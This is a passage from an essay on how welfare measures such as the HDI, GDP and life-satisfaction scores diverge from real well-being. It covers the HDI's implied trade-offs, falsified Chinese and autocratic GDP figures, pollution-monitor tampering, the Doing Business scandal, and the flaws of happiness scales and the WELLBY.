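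W and V can be highly correlated even when the angle is large. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) gives the example of a division's accounting profits and the whole firm's share price, which may move together because both follow the business cycle. Paying managers for profits would still encourage them to neglect the long-term investments that matter to the share price. Similarly, good and bad harvests move both GDP and real welfare, so the two could be highly correlated over the years.

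The formula for the share assumes that every action is equally costly and that doing more of one doesn't change the cost of another. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde 2006) extends it to actions that interact. If an index counts only one of two equally valuable actions and their costs are independent, optimising it can achieve half of the ideal gain. With the degree of interaction in Budde's example, the share rises to three quarters if the actions make each other cheaper and falls to a quarter if they make each other more expensive. In the second case, the department also cuts the uncounted action below its starting level, much as the ministry cut home care. The simple formula therefore overstates the share when goods compete for a budget.

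### The price of a year of life in the HDI

An index can include the right goods but weight them badly. The HDI's formula implies a price for a year of life, though UNDP does not publish one. This price is the extra annual income per person that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, calculated this price for the version of the HDI that UNDP introduced in 2010.

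Ravallion (2011) reports in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that the index implicitly valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A government that maximised Zimbabwe's HDI would therefore have accepted a policy that shortened the average life by a year, provided it raised annual income by 52 cents per person, or $26 over a lifetime of fifty years. The value placed on a year of life was over 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, although income was only 460 times as high.

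The main cause was UNDP's switch in 2010 from the ordinary average of the three components to their geometric mean, which multiplies them. This lowered the implied value of life in all but eight of 169 countries. UNDP wanted to stop countries from fully making up for poor results in one component with good results in another. But when components are multiplied, a small improvement in a very low one has a large effect. The income scale then began at $163, according to The English School's *New HDI 2010*, and Zimbabwe's income was only slightly higher, so its living standard component was close to zero. A few more cents of income raised that component by as large a proportion as an extra year of life raised the health component.

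The 2025 formula is less extreme, because UNDP now starts the income scale at $100. With income Y per person and life expectancy L, the implied price of a year of life at the margin is

Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

The current HDI treats one more year of life expectancy as worth about $340 of annual income per person in Benin and about $5,900 in Kuwait, or 9 and 10 percent of income. For a rough comparison, *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* cites an estimate that people value preventing one death at 120 to 180 times GDP per person. If the person saved has forty years left, each year is worth three to four and a half times annual income. Benin's $340 a year, over a lifetime of 61 years, is five to six times annual income, so by this standard the HDI does not undervalue life there. Some people would reject the standard. The same article describes the economist Sudhir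 Anand's objection that a year of life should have the same value in a rich country as in a poor one.

The index's weight on schooling looks more out of proportion. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, finds that the 2010 index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. Under the 2025 formula, one more year of expected schooling in Benin would offset a fall of more than two and a half years in life expectancy. Someone trying to maximise Benin's HDI would therefore close clinics to keep children enrolled, even if the clinics did much more good.

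Income above $75,000 per person adds nothing to a country's HDI. Brunei's is about $75,800, so a government there trying only to maximise its HDI would give up about $800 per person every year for even the smallest gain in schooling or life expectancy.

According to Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Francisco Rodríguez, on UNDP's side, responded to the criticism by arguing that these trade-offs are not relevant to the HDI and that it is incorrect even to calculate them. Ravallion replied that Rodríguez also criticised the old index for letting one component fully replace another, which is a complaint about trade-offs. Rodríguez's defence is reasonable if people use the HDI only to rank countries, but it fails once a government uses it to choose policies, because choosing policies means making trade-offs.

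*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the alternative to the HDI that Ravallion recommended has more sensible trade-offs, but that the HDI gives more sensible rankings.

### Years of schooling in place of learning

Another weakness of the HDI's knowledge component is that it measures only years of schooling, not what people know. A year of school adds the same amount to the component's score whether or not the pupils learn anything.

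A ministry that only needs to increase years of schooling can do so without improving how much pupils learn, and more cheaply than if it did both. It can raise the school-leaving age without hiring teachers, or move failing pupils up a grade so that fewer drop out. The official figures would be accurate, because children would spend longer in school.

In Baker's model, such a stand-in may be worth little as a target. Suppose that keeping pupils in school longer brings 0.3 units of real benefit for every point it adds to the index, while the same amount of better teaching brings 1 unit and adds nothing to the index. The best weight on the index is then 0.3, which achieves only about 8 percent of the ideal gain. Full weight produces a net loss of 0.2 units.

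Counting both an end and a means to it can also cause problems. The HDI counts both income and schooling, which helps to raise income. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can reach a very valuable goal through an intermediate step, but must then spend a long time in a state where it gets little reward. If the score gives even slight credit for the intermediate step, the agent gets a higher average score by staying there and never going on to the goal. The educational equivalent would be a country that keeps its people studying and never lets them use what they have learned. The agent's behaviour depends on the extreme numbers in the example, and UNDP's scale for expected schooling ends at 18 years, which limits the credit a country can gain this way.

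### Asking people what they would choose

Life satisfaction surveys leave the weighting to respondents, which solves the problem of weights only if their answers reflect everything they want, in the right proportions. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) gives evidence that the answers don't.

Researchers drew up a long list of aspects of well-being from the work of psychologists, philosophers and economists. They then had about 4,600 Americans choose between paired options that combined these aspects in different ways. From these choices, they estimated relative marginal utilities, meaning how much people want a small improvement in one aspect compared with a small improvement in another. For example, if one option offers slightly more life satisfaction and the other slightly better health, and respondents divide evenly between them, the two improvements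 have about the same weight.

Happiness and life satisfaction both had high weights, but so did aspects to do with family, health, security, values and freedoms. If life satisfaction captured everything people want, they would have no reason to care about the other aspects once their level of satisfaction was fixed. A government that maximised life satisfaction might therefore sacrifice security or freedom for a rise in satisfaction, even if its citizens would have refused the trade. Benjamin and colleagues propose using the estimated weights to build a broader index, in which each aspect counts according to how much people want it.

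These weights warrant caution for several reasons. The choices were hypothetical, and respondents could be wrong about what would benefit them. Someone who chooses better health may also assume it would make them more satisfied, even if the question treats the two separately, which would exaggerate the weight on health. The respondents all lived in the United States, so the weights may not apply in other countries. A hedonist could accept every estimate and still deny that people's choices reveal how well their lives go. The broader index would also still depend on what people report about their own lives, and how they answer can change.

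Even so, weighting goods badly may do less damage than leaving them out. Suppose that satisfaction, health and freedom matter equally, but the index gives health and freedom only a fifth of the weight they deserve. In Baker's model with independent costs, optimising this index can still achieve about 60 percent of the ideal gain, compared with only a third if the index left out health and freedom. This gives some support to Hanson's view that a welfare measure should include even noisy components.

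## How officials change the figures and not the facts

The HDI counts years of schooling instead of learning, but the years themselves are real. Officials who need a higher score can often get one more cheaply by changing what statisticians write down. Let T be the value the index would take if everyone followed its rules honestly. The measurement error then has two parts:

e = W − V = (W − T) + (T − V)

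T differs from V because the index omits some goods or weights them badly. W differs from T because of how people take and report the measurements, and this difference can be large even in a well-designed index.

In Baker's model, altering the record, like the childcare subsidy, raises the index without helping anyone, but it usually takes much less effort. Suppose it moves the index five times as much per unit of effort as road repairs do, compared with twice as much for the subsidy. The best weight on the index then falls from 0.2 to about 0.04, and following the index achieves about 2 percent of the ideal gain instead of 10 percent.

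How easily officials can change a figure without changing the facts depends on who reports it, whose standing depends on it, what they can change and who could notice.

| Figure | Who reports it | Whose standing depends on it | What they can change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial GDP in China | Local statistical bureaus | Local officials, who control the bureaus | Industrial output, investment | National statisticians, tax authorities |
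| National GDP in autocracies | The national statistical office | The government | Public investment, government consumption | Trading partners, satellite operators |
| Air pollution in Chinese cities, before automation | Local environmental bureaus | Local officials | Which hours count, or the reading itself | Satellite operators, American consulates |
| Doing Business rank | World Bank staff | National governments, the Bank's managers | Scores on single topics | Other World Bank staff |

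### China's provincial accounts

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an arrangement that invites false reporting. Local statistical bureaus are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments set their budgets and decide who gets promoted. Since the late 1990s the Communist Party has assessed local officials partly on economic growth, so the officials who need a high GDP figure have power over the people who calculate it.

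The national bureau knows this, so it makes its own estimate of national GDP rather than simply adding up the provinces' figures. It has the original survey responses, censuses, customs records and vehicle registrations to draw on. In the mid-1990s the provinces' total was 4 to 6 percent below the national estimate. It rose above the estimate after 2003, and from 2006 it was about 5 percent higher.

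The excess is concentrated in the figures that are easiest to change. On the production side it is entirely in industry, and on the spending side it is in investment, which local governments report project by project, with no audit and no penalty for getting it wrong. By 2016 the provinces' combined investment figure exceeded the national bureau's by about 13 percent of GDP. Total spending has to equal total production, so local statisticians made the two match by recording that their provinces bought far more from outside than they sold, though they had no data for this. Provincial and national totals agree for consumption, which is estimated from household surveys.

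Chen and colleagues used value-added tax receipts to test whether the national bureau corrects the provinces' figures by enough. Industrial firms paid the tax at a standard rate of 17 percent. Most of the money goes to the central government, so a province that invented receipts would have to hand over money it never collected. From 2009 to 2016, receipts from industry grew by about 5.3 percent a year, some 3.4 percentage points more slowly than official industrial output. If receipts kept pace with true output, official GDP growth in 2010–2016, which averaged 11.5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, was about 1.1 points too high. Similar corrections to trade and construction raise the overstatement to 1.8 points. By 2016, official GDP, adjusted for inflation, was about 13 percent above the corrected figure.

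Chen and colleagues also built a statistical model of how provincial industrial output had moved with electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade, national taxes and night-time light up to 2007, then used it to predict output in later years. In a comment published with the study, the economist David Dollar points out that this model gives a much smaller overstatement of growth than the tax method, about 0.6 points a year. Nearly all of the difference comes from 2010 and 2011, when growth was overstated by 3.3 points according to the tax method but slightly understated according to the model. China changed its tax exemptions for exporters around the financial crisis, so receipts could have lagged behind output without any false reporting. For 2012–2016, the tax method gives an overstatement of 1.3 points and the model 1.0. An overstatement of about one point a year is therefore the safer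 conclusion.

Guangdong, Zhejiang and other big coastal provinces seem to report honestly, as they show little distortion under either method. Much of the total distortion comes from ten provinces in the north-east and the interior. Two of these, Liaoning and Inner Mongolia, lowered their reported GDP by about 22 and 11 percent after anti-corruption investigators arrested their leaders. Chen and colleagues had estimated overstatements of 9 and 15 percent. The revisions are poor evidence of the exact amount, because new leaders who blamed their predecessors could use the lower figures to ask Beijing for larger subsidies, as the economist Wei Xiong notes in another comment on the study.

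Xiong's own model explains why officials do not exaggerate without limit. Suppose a province taxes its true output Y at a rate t, but must pass on a share c of the output it reports, Y′. It keeps

tY − cY′

so each invented yuan of output costs it c in revenue. Leaders who stand to gain most from promotion will pay this price for more exaggeration. A province that has already met its growth target may prefer to under-report, which reduces what it owes and leaves some growth in reserve for a bad year. The direction of the error depends on what officials want the figure for.

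A false figure causes harm when someone acts on it. Xiong gives the example of China's famine of 1959–1961, when regional leaders overstated their harvests to support Mao Zedong's plans. The state took grain based on the reported harvests, which left too little for the people who had grown it. It kept exporting grain in 1959 and 1960, after the famine had spread across the country.

### Night-time light and reported growth

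When a national government inflates its own GDP, no higher office can correct it, so checking the figure requires a measure that the government does not produce. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the light that satellites record at night. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and governments cannot edit the satellite images.

The test does not assume that light measures output exactly. It compares how much GDP growth governments report for the same growth in light. Suppose that in democracies GDP rises by 3 percent when light rises by 10 percent. If autocracies have the same relationship between light and output but report a third more growth than they achieve, their GDP will appear to rise by 4 percent. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) describes the regression, which has roughly this form:

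ln(GDP) = country + year + φ₀ ln(light) + φ₁A + φ₂A² + φ₃ (A × ln(light))

Here A measures how authoritarian a country is. The country terms control for fixed differences between countries, and the year terms for worldwide changes over time. If φ₃ is positive, the same growth in light goes with more reported growth in more authoritarian countries.

Using the Freedom in the World index to measure authoritarianism, Martinez found a positive φ₃ in data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The estimates suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, a government whose economy grew by 2 percent reports 2.7 percent. After ten years, its reported GDP would be about 7 percent too high. A replication page titled *Martinez (2022)* re-ran the code in another programming language and got 0.0216 for the main coefficient,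 compared with the published 0.022. This re-run checks the arithmetic without testing the interpretation of the result.

Two further results support this interpretation. The gap is larger where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face weaker constraints, and it varies between parts of GDP. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption, but not figures others can check, such as trade, which the partner country also records. Differences in street lighting alone would not obviously produce that pattern. China's provinces also exaggerate investment, the part of their accounts that nobody audits.

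The weak point in Martinez's method is the assumption that, without manipulation, light would respond to growth in the same way everywhere. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) compares light with local GDP or income in five countries. In Italy and the United States, and roughly in Brazil, activity rises about one for one with light, even between small areas. In Indonesia it rises less than one for one between districts, but closer to one for one between provinces. The relationship therefore varies with the country and the size of the areas compared. Martinez accounts for many differences between countries, including economic structure and level of development, but cannot account for all of them. Allowing each country its own relationship between light and GDP makes the estimates of manipulation markedly smaller.

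The satellite data have faults too. Regan (2025) lists three: older sensors could not register brightness above a maximum, light spills into neighbouring areas, and readings from different satellites are not directly comparable. A series corrected for these faults predicts local development better, especially over time. Random noise in the light data also makes GDP appear less responsive to light, and the effect is strongest where light changes least. If light changed less in democracies than in autocracies, noise alone would create a gap in the direction Martinez found.

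The comparison shows only how much more autocracies overstate growth than democracies do, so 35 percent would be too low if democratic governments exaggerated as well. It is also an average, and a poor guide to any one country. In a 2017 paper that also used night-time light, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin concluded that China's growth may have been understated.

Cities within a country differ in fewer ways than countries do. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) measures manipulation across Chinese cities by comparing their reported GDP with the light they emit. As a check, it also ranks the cities on each measure every year and treats a city as suspect if it ranks much higher for GDP than for light. Using ranks avoids assuming an exact formula that links light to output, though a city of office workers could still look more suspicious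 than a city of floodlit factories.

### Air pollution before and after automatic monitoring

The best evidence comes from China, where the reporting of air pollution changed on a known day but the air itself did not. The central government had made cleaner air a target for local officials, who also collected the pollution readings. Nobody validated the readings that local environmental bureaus submitted, so the bureaus could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014 the government connected the monitors to a system that sends readings to Beijing in real time and raises an alert when neighbouring stations disagree.

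*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the switch. The readings were mainly of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres wide. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so a sudden jump on the day of the switch would suggest that the reporting had changed.

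Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after automation, so the old figures had left out roughly a third of the pollution. The reported readings stayed higher for at least a year. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, nor did the readings from American consulates in five cities. Greenstone and colleagues used the satellite and weather data to estimate what the earlier readings should have been, and their average was 29 percent higher than the reported one. By an estimate they cite, a permanent increase of 35 micrograms per cubic metre shortens the average life in China by 2.24 years.

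The readings suggest that officials adjusted the figures that mattered to them. PM10 determined a city's official air pollution index more than 90 percent of the time. Nitrogen dioxide rarely determined it, and its reported level rose by only 6 percent when monitoring was automated. Sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. PM10 readings also became more variable after automation, as one would expect if someone had been lowering the highest readings.

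Of the 74 cities with enough data to examine separately, 33 showed a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more. Cities with more civil servants convicted of corruption did not clearly under-report more, which suggests that ordinary officials will also falsify data under pressure to meet a target.

The study has fewer weaknesses than the work on GDP, but it still has some. Cities could switch to automated monitoring before their deadline, perhaps in a season when the air was getting cleaner and a jump would be harder to see. Cities that switched exactly on the deadline, and so had less choice over timing, showed a larger jump, of 57 micrograms. Automation also brought stricter rules on how many hours of data a daily average needs, although Greenstone and colleagues found that these rules alone could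 not have produced the jump. And 49 cities reported no PM10 for more than two months before the switch, so the researchers could not compare the days just before and after it in those cities.

The false figures also affected what people did. After automation, online searches for face masks roughly tripled, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent. Publicity about pollution increased at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the better figures. But people who believe the air is clean have less reason to protect themselves, so the false figures probably lowered V as well as raising e.

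### Cleaning the air around the monitor

An official can also change what the instrument measures without altering the record. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of officials spraying water in front of a monitor. The instrument still works properly and the bureau reports its reading truthfully, but the reading no longer represents the city.

Unlike a false report, spraying near a pollution monitor does a little good. Suppose that spraying lowers the reading at a city's only monitor by 20 micrograms, and that 5,000 of the city's 2 million residents live close enough to breathe the cleaner air. The official figure falls by 20 micrograms, but the average resident's exposure falls by only 0.05.

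An auditor who checks the bureau's records against the instrument will find that they match, so only measurements taken elsewhere could reveal the effect of spraying. Greenstone and colleagues' comparison would also miss spraying that went on both before and after automation, because it would lower the readings in both periods. Their figure of 35 micrograms is the error that automation removed, and some error may have remained.

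When falsifying the report becomes harder, officials have more reason to interfere with the measurement itself. In 2017 a court in Xi'an, China, jailed environmental officials who had stuffed cotton gauze into the air inlets of automatic monitors the year before. The gauze didn't clean even the air around the monitors, so this method belongs with false reporting. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* investigates another method, switching monitors off at convenient moments. Officials can also win over the people who run the equipment. A discussant's slides on *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a study of pollution control in China, describe how a monitoring reform led to procurement deals and then to new under-reporting. The collusive ties in that study formed in response to the reform, so a check that works at first may not keep working.

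### The Doing Business ranking

In these cases researchers had to infer manipulation from inconsistent figures, but investigators of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report could read internal documents and question the staff. The report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments treated the ranking as a target, although it did not measure welfare. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

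The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 on changes to the 2018 and 2020 editions. China had been heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition, at a time when the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. According to WilmerHale, senior managers pressed the team, which then changed some of China's data. China came 78th, the same as the year before. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the data were changed, disputed the firm's account of her role. By the time of the report she was head of the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in the post.

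The pressure here came from inside the World Bank. Unlike China's local statisticians, who work for local officials, the Bank's staff did not work for the Chinese government, but their managers needed its support. Some of the errors made a country look worse. The Bank's 2020 review found that Azerbaijan should have ranked 28th in the 2020 edition, not 34th. The investigation covered only two editions, so it cannot show how often staff altered scores in other years.

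For most countries, the Bank assessed the rules that an imaginary standard company would face in the largest business city. A government could therefore also improve its rank by making real reforms, such as simplifying permits, in that city alone.

The Bank ended Doing Business in 2021. Its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), covered 50 economies in its first edition in 2024. It scores regulations, public services and how well both work in practice, using surveys of firms as well as experts. The Bank publishes the underlying data and gives no overall ranking, so managers no longer have an overall rank to bargain over. But governments can still care about the separate scores, and it is too early to tell whether the new design resists the kind of pressure that distorted the old one.

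### Pressure on statistical offices

A government can also act against the people who would notice a false figure. In the discussion of Chen and colleagues' study, the economist Eswar Prasad recalled a senior Chinese official who distrusted the national bureau's GDP figures, calculated different ones and presented them to the cabinet. Two weeks later, the bureau told the official in a letter that no other institution could legally collect data on GDP.

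Officials in democracies face such pressure too. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring in July and lowered its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures rigged, without giving evidence. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as late replies from employers arrive. The dismissal gives later commissioners a reason to fear reporting bad news more than good news, which over time could push errors towards favourable figures. It does not show that anyone falsified a figure before or after it.

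In 2007, Argentina's government replaced the officials in charge of the consumer price index. For several years afterwards, official inflation was less than half the rate that most private economists estimated.

A price index is an attractive figure to falsify because it affects many others. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by removing inflation from the growth in spending. If spending rises by 25 percent and prices by 20 percent, real output grows by about 4 percent. But if the statistical office reports only 10 percent inflation, output appears to grow by about 14 percent, even though every factory and shop has reported its sales truthfully. Checking sales or tax receipts would not reveal the falsification. Chen and colleagues had no independent price data for China, so their estimate of its real growth relies on the official price indices.

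## How reported happiness can rise without people being better off

Reported life satisfaction is much harder to check than economic output. An auditor can compare an output figure with tax receipts or night-time light, but only the respondent knows what an answer about life satisfaction is based on. Even if interviewers record every answer correctly and statisticians average the answers honestly, the score may rise while people's lives stay the same or get worse.

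### How a person arrives at a number

Suppose an interviewer asks you how satisfied you are with your life, from 0 to 10. You have to judge how your life is going, compare it with some standard, such as what you once hoped for, and turn the result into a number. In one Australian survey, people typically did all this in 11 seconds.

Fabian (2021) explains in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* that respondents have to decide which parts of their lives count, over what period, and how to weigh them against each other. They also have to decide what the ends of the scale mean. A 10 might mean the best life any human being could have, or the best that is realistic for someone of the respondent's age. When researchers ask the same people twice within two weeks, their answers correlate at only 0.5 to 0.7. Chance variation largely averages out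 in a large sample, but anything that moves many answers in the same direction shifts the average, and policymakers can exploit that.

Changing the order of survey questions can raise reported happiness. Fabian cites the economist Angus Deaton and the psychologist Arthur Stone, who found that people give lower scores if the interviewer has just asked them about politics. Deaton had earlier found that in Gallup's American data this effect was much larger than the fall in scores during the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. A statistical office could therefore produce an apparent recovery by moving the political questions to the end of the interview.

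A government could also change the standard by which people judge their lives, for instance by persuading them to expect less, or influence the reported number directly. *Issues with Futarchy*, a critique of Hanson's proposal, predicts that firms with money at stake would run social media campaigns to change which number people associate with an ordinary life. It also predicts that they would bribe pollsters or try to influence who answers the polls.

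Changing who answers a survey can have a large effect on average reported happiness. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people in a sample would answer 8 and the other 100 would answer 3, which gives an average of 7.5. If half of the unhappy group stop answering the phone, the average rises to about 7.7, although nobody's life has improved. People may also report being happier than they are because they fear the consequences of answering honestly.

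### Getting used to hardship

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want only what they can realistically get, and to take pleasure in small mercies. They may then report that they are content while they are still hungry, ill or without rights. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only 2.5 percent of them described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

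The Conversation's *Why happiness is not enough to replace GDP* applies this argument to life satisfaction and points out that average scores in Britain stayed stable after the 2008 crisis despite the hardship it caused. This is weak evidence of adaptation, because an average can also stay stable if the hardship falls on a minority.

Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) describes research in which people's average life satisfaction fell when they acquired a moderate disability and had almost fully recovered two years later. After a severe disability, the recovery was incomplete. People also get used to good things. About a year after a rise in income, two-thirds or more of the gain in satisfaction has worn off, because people's aspirations have risen too.

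If a disabled person really feels as good as before, a hedonist would consider their score accurate, but an objective-list theorist would consider it too high because the person still cannot do many valuable things. Either way, a government that maximises life satisfaction has little reason to prevent or relieve conditions that people get used to. It could cut services for people with long-term disabilities and expect much of the fall in their scores to disappear before the next election.

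Frey and Stutzer ask whether a court should award less compensation to accident victims who adapt quickly. Such a rule would give victims a reason to hide how well they were coping. Deciding whether the rule is fair requires some principle other than maximising happiness.

### When a 7 changes its meaning

With adaptation, people's satisfaction actually recovers. Fabian distinguishes this from scale norming, in which people change what they mean by the numbers on the scale. Their scores can then change while their satisfaction stays the same, or their satisfaction can change without affecting their scores.

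His leading example comes from a lottery that New Zealand uses to give visas to Tongans. Researchers asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from poorest to richest. The winners who had moved to New Zealand earned considerably more but placed themselves no higher than the losers did. When asked where they had stood while still in Tonga, however, these winners put their old lives 0.75 steps below their present ones. They apparently knew they had become richer but were now using a ladder with richer people at the top.

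Sceptics answer that people misremember the past. Fabian therefore asked 278 students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a graph of their life satisfaction over the previous ten years, and to rate it with a number for today and another for ten years ago. Bad memory should affect the graph and the numbers alike. Yet for 13.6 percent of respondents, the two conflicted in a way that scale norming would explain. Some drew a large rise or fall but gave almost the same number for both dates, and others drew a rise but gave numbers that fell, or the reverse. Fabian did not ask people what the numbers meant to them, so some of the conflicts could come from careless answers or from respondents for whom one point covers a very wide range.

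People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Researchers can detect this with vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents in every country rate on the same scale. If Danes give the same imaginary person a higher score than Italians do, they probably rate themselves more generously too. Fabian cites a study of ten European countries in which Denmark fell from first place to fifth after a correction of this kind.

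Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to measure how the scale moves over time. They write the reported score in year t as

reported score = (h − k) / d

where h is satisfaction on a fixed scale, k is how far the whole scale has shifted since the first year, and d is how much it has stretched. If h stays at 8 but the scale shifts up by 2 points, people report 6. If the scale stretches by 10 percent instead, they report 7.3.

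To estimate how far the scale has moved, Prati and Senik compare what people reported in the past with how they now rate that same past. Suppose people reported 7 both last year and this year, but now rate last year as an 8. On today's scale, life has become a point worse. If the scale has only shifted, this year's satisfaction on last year's scale is 7 + (7 − 8) = 6. If the scale has only stretched or shrunk, it is 7 × 7/8, or about 6.1. The official score has stayed at 7, so the error has grown by about a point.

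Something like this seems to have happened in Ukraine. Average reported satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected index shows that the Russian invasion greatly reduced satisfaction. Prati and Senik find a similar hidden fall in 2020, when reported scores stayed surprisingly flat in many countries despite the Covid pandemic. In the United States, by contrast, reported satisfaction barely changed between the late 1950s and the early 2000s, while the corrected index rose roughly in line with GDP per person and the Human Development Index. A government relying on the raw scores would have concluded that half a century of progress in health, education and income had not made Americans better off.

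These corrections depend heavily on memory. Prati and Senik allow for memory errors but assume that the errors are the same size on average whether people look back one year or five. They also accept that nobody has separated a moving scale from real adaptation, because both produce the same reported scores. Perhaps Americans did become harder to satisfy as they grew richer, and now judge their past by today's aspirations. Under either explanation, the Ukrainian figures show that average life satisfaction can stay the same through a disaster, so using it to guide decisions is risky.

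### Unequal steps on the scale

Even if nobody changes how they use the scale, averaging the scores treats its steps as equal, so going from 3 to 4 counts as the same improvement as going from 8 to 9.

Suppose one policy would leave everybody reporting a happiness of 6, while another would leave half the population at 4 and half at 7. The first has the higher average, 6 compared with 5.5. But suppose the step from 6 to 7 represents three times as large a gain in actual happiness as each of the other steps. A 7 then counts as 9, and the second policy has the higher average, 6.5 compared with 6.

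If one policy puts at least as many people as another at or above every number on the scale, no choice of step sizes can reverse their ranking. Here the first policy puts more people at 5 or above and the second puts more at 7 or above, so neither meets this condition. Even a policy that met it might not be better, since people who give the same answer can differ in how satisfied they are.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that real data are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for securely ranking groups by average happiness. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research, and the data met the conditions in none of them. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that happiness follows a particular distribution, such as the normal. Assuming a log-normal distribution instead, in which a few people are far happier than everyone else, can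 reverse the result. The working-paper version gives the example of Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Whether it appears to have made people happier depends on which of the two distributions one assumes.

This shows that rankings can reverse, but not that the scale people actually use would reverse them. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, a study they revised in June 2026, measure how uneven a set of steps is:

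C = sd(step sizes) / largest possible sd

C is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. In the example above, C is about 0.17.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers 0 to 10 along a line, with gaps that matched how they had used the scale. The average C was also about 0.17, and other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. About 36 percent of respondents chose perfectly equal gaps, and very few had a C above 0.5. So the steps in my example are no more uneven than an average respondent's, although people differ in which parts of the scale they stretch.

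They also recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. About 60 percent could change sign under some choice of step sizes, but only about 25 percent could with a C of up to 0.2. Among the statistically significant main findings, almost none could. The reversal in the example happens so easily because the two policies affect people at different points on the scale, which Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik also identified as the source of reversals in earlier work.

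This answers Bond and Lang well if we want to know whether unemployment makes people less satisfied. It is less reassuring for a government choosing between a jobs programme and a tax cut, because that choice depends on how much unemployment matters compared with income. Using data on 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimate that an extra $226,000 a year would make up for being unemployed if the steps are equal. If C can be as high as 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

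When the steps on a scale are unequal, policymakers can also raise the total with less real improvement by targeting people where the steps are smallest. On the uneven scale above, moving three people from 4 to 5 adds three points to the national total, while moving two people from 6 to 7 adds only two, even though the second change does twice as much good.

### The case for the target, and the WELLBY

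The economists Richard Layard, Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark and Christian Krekel know these objections and still think that governments should aim at life satisfaction. Layard argues that appeals to freedom or kindness do little to settle how a state should treat criminals or deal with traffic. He therefore thinks policymakers need one overall goal, and that human happiness is the only convincing candidate. A satisfaction score counts everyone equally, whereas GDP gives more weight to the preferences of people with more money to spend. The score also covers friendship, security and other things without a price, and respondents decide for themselves how much each part of life matters. However, Benjamin and colleagues' evidence counts against relying on satisfaction alone.

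The defenders also have evidence that reported happiness is informative. People who report being happy smile more in company, sleep better and are less likely to kill themselves, and their friends and families also rate them as happy. Kaiser and the economist Andrew Oswald found that the less satisfied people are with their jobs or homes, the more likely they are to leave them, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. Frey and Stutzer, who oppose making happiness the target, accept that reported happiness is a satisfactory approximation to individual welfare for many purposes, and they do not think maximising national income would be any better.

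Britain has gone further than most countries in putting a price on life satisfaction. In 2021 the Treasury issued guidance on using the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Inflation alone would bring the central figure to roughly £17,000 in 2026. If a befriending scheme raises the satisfaction of 1,000 lonely people by 0.2 points for two years, it produces 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.2 million in 2019 prices.

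The lower end of the range comes from the value the government places on a year of healthy life. The upper end comes from estimates of how much income raises life satisfaction, and Kaiser and Lepinteur's results suggest that such estimates depend on how people use the scale.

Adaptation can make a WELLBY calculation look odd. Suppose a lasting loss lowers someone's satisfaction by one point at first, and the effect fades steadily to nothing over two years. The total loss is one WELLBY, or £13,000, even if the person lives with the consequences for another forty years. If the loss were a disability, officials would normally value it with a separate measure of health, but people adapt to other kinds of loss too.

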